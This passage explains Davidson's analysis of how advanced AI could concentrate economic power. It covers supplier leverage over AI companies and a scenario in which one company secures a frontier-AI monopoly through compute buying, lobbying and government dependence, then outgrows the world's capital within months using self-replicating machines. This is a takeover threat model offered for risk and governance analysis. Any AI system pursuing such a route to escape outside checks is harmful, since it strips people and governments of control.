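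The companies that supply the project may become more important too. AI can design a better machine, but building it still requires factories, materials and equipment, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson expects large gains from trade between AI companies and the owners of these physical assets. The owners might keep most of the gains if several AI companies compete, but a single company with advanced AI can charge a monopoly price. A supplier such as ASML would also have more leverage if the AI companies were close rivals, because it could refuse the leader and wait a few months to work with the runner-up.

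Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, which he thinks unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its own research and buying most of the available computing, and then protect it by lobbying and by making the government depend on its services. Next it would need more physical capital than everyone else combined. In his example it starts with $1 trillion of machines that can build copies of themselves. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so if the company's machines doubled every month, it would pass that total in nine months:

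$$\$1 \text{ trillion} \times 2^9 = \$512 \text{ trillion}$$

He would bet against doubling that fast immediately after AI reaches human level, though he later came to think it more plausible after a further burst of progress in AI software. The government would also have strong security reasons to intervene, because a company with that much industry could build weapons.

In this scenario a cutoff works only early on. At the start the company still buys chips, machines and raw materials from others, and stopping those sales would stop its growth. By the seventh or eighth month it might make nearly everything itself, and *e* would be close to zero however frightened everyone had become. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks even a small nation with a large enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless other countries attacked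 it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. They would have to act while the leader still needed them, when it would also look least threatening and be offering them the fastest growth they had ever had.
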